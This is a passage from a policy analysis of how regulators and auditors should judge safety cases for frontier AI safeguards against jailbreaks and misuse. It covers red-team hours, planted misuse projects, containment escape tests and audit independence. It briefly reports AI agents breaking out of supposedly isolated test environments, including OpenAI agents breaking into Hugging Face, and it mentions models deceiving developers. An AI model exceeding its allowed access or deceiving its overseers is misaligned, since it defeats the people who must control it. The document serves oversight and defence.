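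A catalogue also goes out of date. ENISA gives points for the work of inventing a new type of attack only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators assume attackers already have the technique, so a similar card may score lower than it would have a few years earlier. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment ratings as tools get cheaper. A catalogue of jailbreaks would probably go out of date much faster, and an automated attack tool that anyone could run would also remove most of the points for expertise.

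### Letting the state choose the attacker

The developer of the weapons chatbot chose which attacker its own safety case would consider, and a developer that does this can choose one it is able to stop. A government could instead set a design basis threat, which would specify the attacker's budget, skill and patience, and developers would have to show that their safeguards hold against that attacker. Governments may also know more than companies about who is trying to obtain weapons.

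A live exercise would also be applicable here, with planted attackers attempting misuse projects. As in the NRC's earlier practice, the attackers would have to be independent of the developer and meet a common standard of skill.

A design basis threat is hard to apply to AI mainly because attackers can copy each other's methods. The nuclear industry's version describes a group that has to bring its own people and equipment, and a weak group does not become stronger because special forces once broke into a similar plant. With AI, a novice who copies an expert's jailbreak gets past the safeguards as easily as the expert did. A design basis threat for AI would therefore have to specify what attackers can obtain from others as well as what they can do themselves, and the government would have to revise it whenever a powerful technique became public.

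## What AI regulators and auditors ask for and what they should accept

Most rules and agreements on frontier AI so far are closer to requiring disclosure than to requiring strong safeguards. A developer can satisfy a law that requires only disclosure by fully describing a weak safeguard. The main exception is a European code whose signatories promise safeguards that withstand attack, though they largely decide for themselves what counts as withstanding it.

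### What the rules require now

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting describe the code as a voluntary way for companies to comply with duties under the EU's AI Act.

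Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or retraining that strips out a model's refusals. Before they put a model on the market, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. The justification must include a safety margin, meaning an allowance for error, that takes into account that attackers may get around the safeguards. Signatories also have to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which in effect lists some of the defeaters in advance.

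The Code does not define "sufficiently". Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and may express an estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". They must specify which attackers their defences against model theft should stop. The measure on misuse safeguards does not require this, although signatories' risk scenarios may identify the attackers. A claim that a filter is robust means little unless the developer specifies which attackers it should stop.

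California's SB 53 is a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists what a framework must describe, including how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations work. A developer can describe its approach without showing that it is good enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment.

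Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with SB 53 while stating that it does essentially nothing about these risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group prefers New York's RAISE Act, which required "reasonable" safety protocols in the version the legislature passed in 2025. This standard lets outsiders ask whether a company's safeguards are good enough, but doesn't specify how hard they should be to break.

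OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the EU's rules. A developer that writes one framework for both has some reason to follow the stricter text, so the EU's wording may influence safeguards elsewhere.

At the federal level, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, describes it in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards exist, auditors can check only whether a company does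 what it has promised. Companies will need to provide evidence of attack resistance under the accord only if the standards include a test of it.

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Several concern safety cases: nobody has defined acceptable risk, developers do not have to submit safety evidence before release, no independent body verifies their claims, and the government lacks the power to stop a deployment. The AI Security Institute can test models only if companies cooperate, and their cooperation does not guarantee access before release or action when the institute's assessment differs from the developer's.

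The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. For the weapons chatbot, the government would set the threshold $T$ and the developer would argue that its product stays below it. At present, a developer can choose both the threshold and the evidence.

### What auditors and developers propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information verify companies' safety claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly one system. At the fourth level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

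Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. A company that wanted to deceive an auditor could, for example, apply stricter filters to the auditor's account than to other accounts. An auditor can make this trick harder by buying ordinary accounts and repeating some of the tests on them.

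The most useful proposal for safety cases is that audit reports should state their assumptions, and that a finding should lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews with automated checks on the parts that change quickly, such as a service's configuration.

The paper's lead author works at AVERI, which promotes such audits. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI systems or certify products. Some of these organisations would gain work if governments required audits. This is a reason to examine the assumption that private auditors should do most of the work, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

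OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, covers the period before release and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

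*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Under these guidelines, a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company keeps a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case.

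These rules mostly support a containment or monitoring argument about models in training. They do not cover jailbreaks of a public product, although a dissent report would be just as useful there. OpenAI also has an interest in setting the terms, since its guidelines came after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. The people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, so their vetoes are weaker than an outsider's would be when the company is losing ground to a rival.

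*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) calls for legislation requiring large developers to publish a report every six months on the risk that remains after safeguards. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the unredacted report, question the developer, and publish a review of whether the report's conclusions hold. Anthropic wants readers to be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

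The framework would have developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents leaves out the discovery of a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm. The definition covers stolen or maliciously altered model weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer. If attackers broke a model's safeguards the week after a risk report, the developer might not have to publish a new assessment for almost six months. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk from a public jailbreak passes the threshold in three months.

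Anthropic also has an interest, because it sells the products that such a law would cover. One of its options would let the regulator act only on a fixed list of violations, not on the regulator's own view of the risk. That would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market the same month. The list does include a finding by an independent evaluator that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk despite its safeguards, so the regulator's power to act would depend heavily on the evidence that evaluators accept.

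### What should count for each claim

The last column of the table shows how much each row is based on what testers, developers or regulators already do, and how much on reasoning from the weaknesses of current evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that should count | Who should produce it | What should not count | What should void the claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cost | The time, skill and tools behind the cheapest attack that worked, and a separate cost for repeating it | Outside testers of proven skill who may adapt their attacks | Hours of testing without the testers' skill, rules and results; pass rates on old attacks | Somebody breaks the safeguards for less than the claimed cost | Mostly practice |
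| Limited gain | Results for the unprotected or jailbroken model and for named, dated tools on the same hard tasks | Outside specialists in the threat | The developer's own severity score; a baseline that includes rivals' jailbroken models | A jailbreak gives dangerous help that no listed tool can give | Partly practice |
| Monitoring | The share of planted misuse projects stopped in time, for every route to the model | Testers whom the monitoring staff do not know about | Numbers of banned accounts; average flag rates | Too many projects finish before the response, or a route without records opens | Mostly reasoning |
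| Containment | A full list of permitted actions, the worst total harm they allow, and the results of escape attempts | The developer for the list; outside testers for the escapes | A statement that the system is isolated; a proof whose specification nobody checked | An action or connection outside the list, or a new model nobody has tested in the same limits | Partly practice |

Evaluators have the most practice with the attack cost row. AISI already times its experts until they succeed, and smart-card laboratories score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. Developers still often report testing hours alone. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, requires developers of models that could help with chemical or biological weapons to verify that testers cannot discover a universal jailbreak in "thousands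 of hours of red-teaming". METR cautions that the safeguards in its template may not be sufficient.

How much those hours support depends on the attacker. Suppose testers work for $S$ hours and find nothing, and each hour has the same chance of a discovery. By the rule of three, the true rate is at most about $3/S$ per hour, with 95% confidence. To keep the chance of success for an attacker with $B$ hours below $\varepsilon$, the developer needs

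$$S \ge \frac{3B}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3B}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a 5% chance, $S$ has to be about 58 times $B$. A clean test of 3,000 hours therefore supports the claim only for an attacker who is as skilled as the testers and spends up to about 51 hours, a little more than a week of full-time work. The same test covers more than 500 hours if the testers find jailbreaks ten times as fast as the attacker, but only about five if the attacker is ten times as fast as the testers. An auditor who knows only that the test took 3,000 hours cannot tell which case applies.

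The rules testers work under matter as much as their skill. A bounty programme may close testers' accounts, forbid automation or pay only for complete success, and each restriction makes testers less likely to find a successful attack. A developer should also have to report partial successes, because a technique that gets the model to answer half of the harmful requests today may need only one improvement to become a universal jailbreak.

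The EU Code already gives evaluators the most useful kind of access for testing whether jailbreaks give attackers only limited gain. Signatories must let an adequate number of independent evaluators test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, free of charge, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Tests of that version estimate the most that any jailbreak could unlock. If even the unprotected model adds little to what attackers can get from other tools, the developer can make something close to an inability claim and worry less about individual jailbreaks. If it adds a lot, the developer has to rely on its classifiers to limit jailbreaks to harmless requests.

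The Code exempts a model from its commitments on theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible when the less capable model is worse at everything, but a model with a lower average score might still be better at one step of making a weapon. The two models therefore have to be compared on the dangerous tasks themselves.

The method in the monitoring row comes from mock attacks on nuclear plants. To claim with 95% confidence that its monitoring stops at least 95% of projects in time, a developer would need to plant 59 projects and stop them all. If it missed one, it would need to plant 93 and stop the other 92. The projects would also have to use a wide range of techniques. At two weeks per project, 59 projects would take one tester more than two years. A company with billions in revenue can afford that, and the result would be much more informative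 than a count of bans.

An outsider must plan the monitoring exercise, because staff who know a test is under way will look harder. But a senior person at the developer has to know about the test, so that nobody reports a tester to the police. The auditor should also get the date each account first received harmful help. Otherwise the developer could measure detection time from the first flag, which leaves out the slowest part of detection.

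The containment row includes a request for escape attempts because OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed in 2026 that their test environments were isolated. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, according to 卜. If these records cover every connection, an auditor could use them to check whether a model had ever acted outside its limits.

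If a safety case needs both a high attack cost and fast detection, the auditor should test detection against the attacks that beat the safeguards, as with any two layers of defense. The assurance level an audit needs also depends on the claim. Outsiders can test much of an attack cost claim with ordinary accounts, but an audit of a monitoring or containment claim depends on internal records, so it probably needs at least the second level.

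### Thresholds that go out of date

Developers who oppose fixed thresholds can point to the EU's experience. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and that many of these would no longer be near the frontier. A rule that safeguards must withstand seven hours of expert attack could go out of date even faster, once a program can do the expert's work.

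Relying on judgement also has a weakness, because the developer usually does the judging. A signatory of the EU Code can meet a criterion it wrote itself, and two companies can disagree about whether the same safeguard is sufficient. The AI Office can challenge these judgements, but that takes expertise. In 2025 the Code's drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, recruit faster and pay more.

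A design basis threat for AI would be a compromise in which the regulator specifies the attacker and leaves the method open. If the specified attacker had 30,000 dollars, six months and every technique published up to the test date, the set of techniques would stay current without a new rule. The auditor would judge whether the tests represented that attacker.

A threshold on testing effort is the worst kind because a developer can reach any number of hours by hiring more weak testers. The safeguards then look stronger as more of these testers fail to break them.

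### How much to publish

Anyone who reads an audit report can copy a jailbreak printed in it, and using the copy takes almost no effort. Auditors therefore have a stronger reason to withhold a working prompt than to withhold the details of most software flaws, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. But outsiders who cannot see any details have to trust the people who can, and both the developer and its auditor may prefer a result that draws little attention.

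Under the EU Code, evaluators who follow a developer's disclosure procedure have to wait at most 30 business days before publishing, and the developer may not retaliate against them in court or by technical means. The developer can delay publication longer in exceptional cases, for example if it would materially increase the risk. Almost any working jailbreak for a dangerous capability meets that condition, so a developer could invoke the exception routinely. The exception would be safer if it let developers delay publication of the technique but not of the fact that the attack succeeded.

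Anthropic would let developers redact trade secrets and dangerous details if they note what kind of information they removed. The evaluator would see the full text and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. Brundage and colleagues would similarly give complete reports to boards and sometimes to regulators, and summaries to the public. Both arrangements depend on the evaluator's freedom to disagree in public. Anthropic's framework would protect that freedom by letting evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

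Most of the evidence in the table does not reveal how to carry out an attack. An auditor can publish how long the easiest attack took, how skilled the attackers were, what share of their requests got answered and when the test took place. The public can use these figures to compare developers and to notice when a claim is out of date. The auditor can withhold the attack techniques until the weakness is patched, which may mean indefinitely if nobody knows how to patch it. In that case, at least the regulator should have them.

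### Who pays the auditor

If developers choose and pay their auditors, even honest auditors can produce a misleading result. Suppose a flawed safety case has a 20% chance of passing with any one auditor. A developer that can consult five and publish the best opinion has a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

of finding one who passes it, if the auditors' errors are independent. No auditor has to lie for this to happen. If an agency assigns one auditor at random, the chance stays at 20%.

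Anthropic calls this practice "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The government or a common industry fund would pay the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

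The arrangements companies have actually made are closer and more informal. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, points out that the White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators can see records that no visitor would think to request, but they depend on the company for their access and may come to share its view of what is reasonable. They are well placed to collect evidence on monitoring and containment, but someone else should decide whether that evidence is enough.

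Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations qualify. If six large companies look for auditors in the same month, they will compete for those few, and some may settle for a firm that can check procedures but cannot break a classifier. Anthropic would eventually like a government agency to be able to do the evaluator's job itself. AISI can already do much of it, which supports the British committee's view that the government should protect and strengthen the institute.

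### Smaller developers

Producing the full set of evidence would cost a large developer little compared with training a frontier model, but it could keep a small developer out of the market. To spare small companies, the EU Code allows them simplified compliance and less detailed reports. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that use more than $10^{25}$ operations on a model and also have either more than 500 million dollars in yearly AI revenue or more than a billion dollars in yearly research spending.

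These exemptions are based on the size of the company, although the risk depends on the model. An attacker will choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to exploit, so one exempt developer with a capable and poorly protected model can undo much of the protection that others pay for. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Such a threshold would also be fairer to most small developers, whose models are not capable enough to need these safeguards. They could make an inability claim instead.

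Regulators can lower the cost of evidence for a small developer with a dangerous model without lowering the standard. FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on its random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging by its average prices and the number of jailbreaks it found. Those sums exclude the work of building the toolkit, but a shared toolkit would spread that work across the industry. A publicly funded laboratory could run this kind of search on any model as a first screen. Only developers whose models passed would need the expensive tests with adaptive attackers, and the others would know what to fix first.

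A small developer can also avoid part of the burden by offering less. It can buy access to a larger company's filtered model, restrict dangerous topics to verified users, or block them for everyone. These options are unattractive to a company that competes by being open, but a company that cannot afford to test a safeguard has little basis for claiming that it works.

### What a failed claim should trigger

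In his November 2026 essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes his statement that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

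This decision is separate from the training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will always punish a developer for waiting.

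Pausing releases is the right response when a claim fails before launch, and the EU Code requires much the same. Signatories may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards and reassess the risk. But the passage about the classifiers includes no test, score or attacker, so outsiders cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short or what result would end the pause. Amodei also suggested, by Johnson's account, that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, so the company might lower its standard if rivals did not wait. A regulator that accepts such a pause as evidence of good practice should ask for the standard in writing and have someone other than the company confirm when the classifiers meet it.

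Some critics would not accept Anthropic's word. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. An outside test of the classifiers would be more likely to persuade such critics than another company statement, and would give Anthropic better grounds for releasing the models.

If a claim fails after launch, the developer has to act while people are using the product. How long it can take follows from its own risk estimate. In the invented weapons example, the uplift is 0.35 successes a year with working safeguards and 1.45 without them. If the threshold is 0.5, the safeguards can be down for a fraction $t$ of the year as long as

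$$0.35(1-t) + 1.45\,t \le 0.5,$$

which gives $t \le 0.136$, or about 50 days. With a threshold of 0.4, it would be 17 days. The days count from the moment the jailbreak starts to circulate, and a second failure in the same year has to share them. The calculation is cautious in treating the risk as rising at once, but it leaves out the help that attackers have saved before the patch.

A safety case could include such a time limit and the steps the developer will take before it expires. If a tester or user broke the safeguards for less than the claimed cost, the developer would immediately inform its auditor and the regulator, and send requests on the affected topic to a weaker model. If monitoring also proved unreliable, the developer would restrict that topic to verified users. If neither measure worked within the time limit, it would withdraw the model. A failure of the safeguards against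 cyber misuse would not by itself require the developer to block biology requests. A jailbreak that gave the attacker no added capability would void the claim about attack cost, but the case as a whole might still hold.

Agreeing on these steps beforehand would keep both sides from having to improvise, as the US government did when it made a decision about Fable 5 within a day. Some steps should be automatic. Under OpenAI's rule for training runs, a run pauses automatically if nobody answers an alert in time. The same rule would work for a public service if the automatic step were mild, such as switching one topic to an older model. Full withdrawal affects millions of users, so a person who has to give reasons should decide on it.

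The proposals differ on who that person should be. OpenAI gives each of several senior leaders a veto over training. Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers a choice between an agency that can impose remedies itself and one that has to go to court, with a fast procedure for imminent danger. In November, Amodei suggested that Congress could empower a federal standards centre to decide when a pause is warranted. The developer will usually be able to act fastest, and should have to act first. But it also loses money by acting, so someone outside the company needs the power to stop a deployment once the developer's time to act has run out. The British committee lists the lack of that power as one of the ten gaps it identified.

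None of these steps works once a model's weights are public, so the developer would have to show before publication that the model is acceptably safe with its safeguards removed. A regulator's only chance to refuse the release is also before publication. The committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap.
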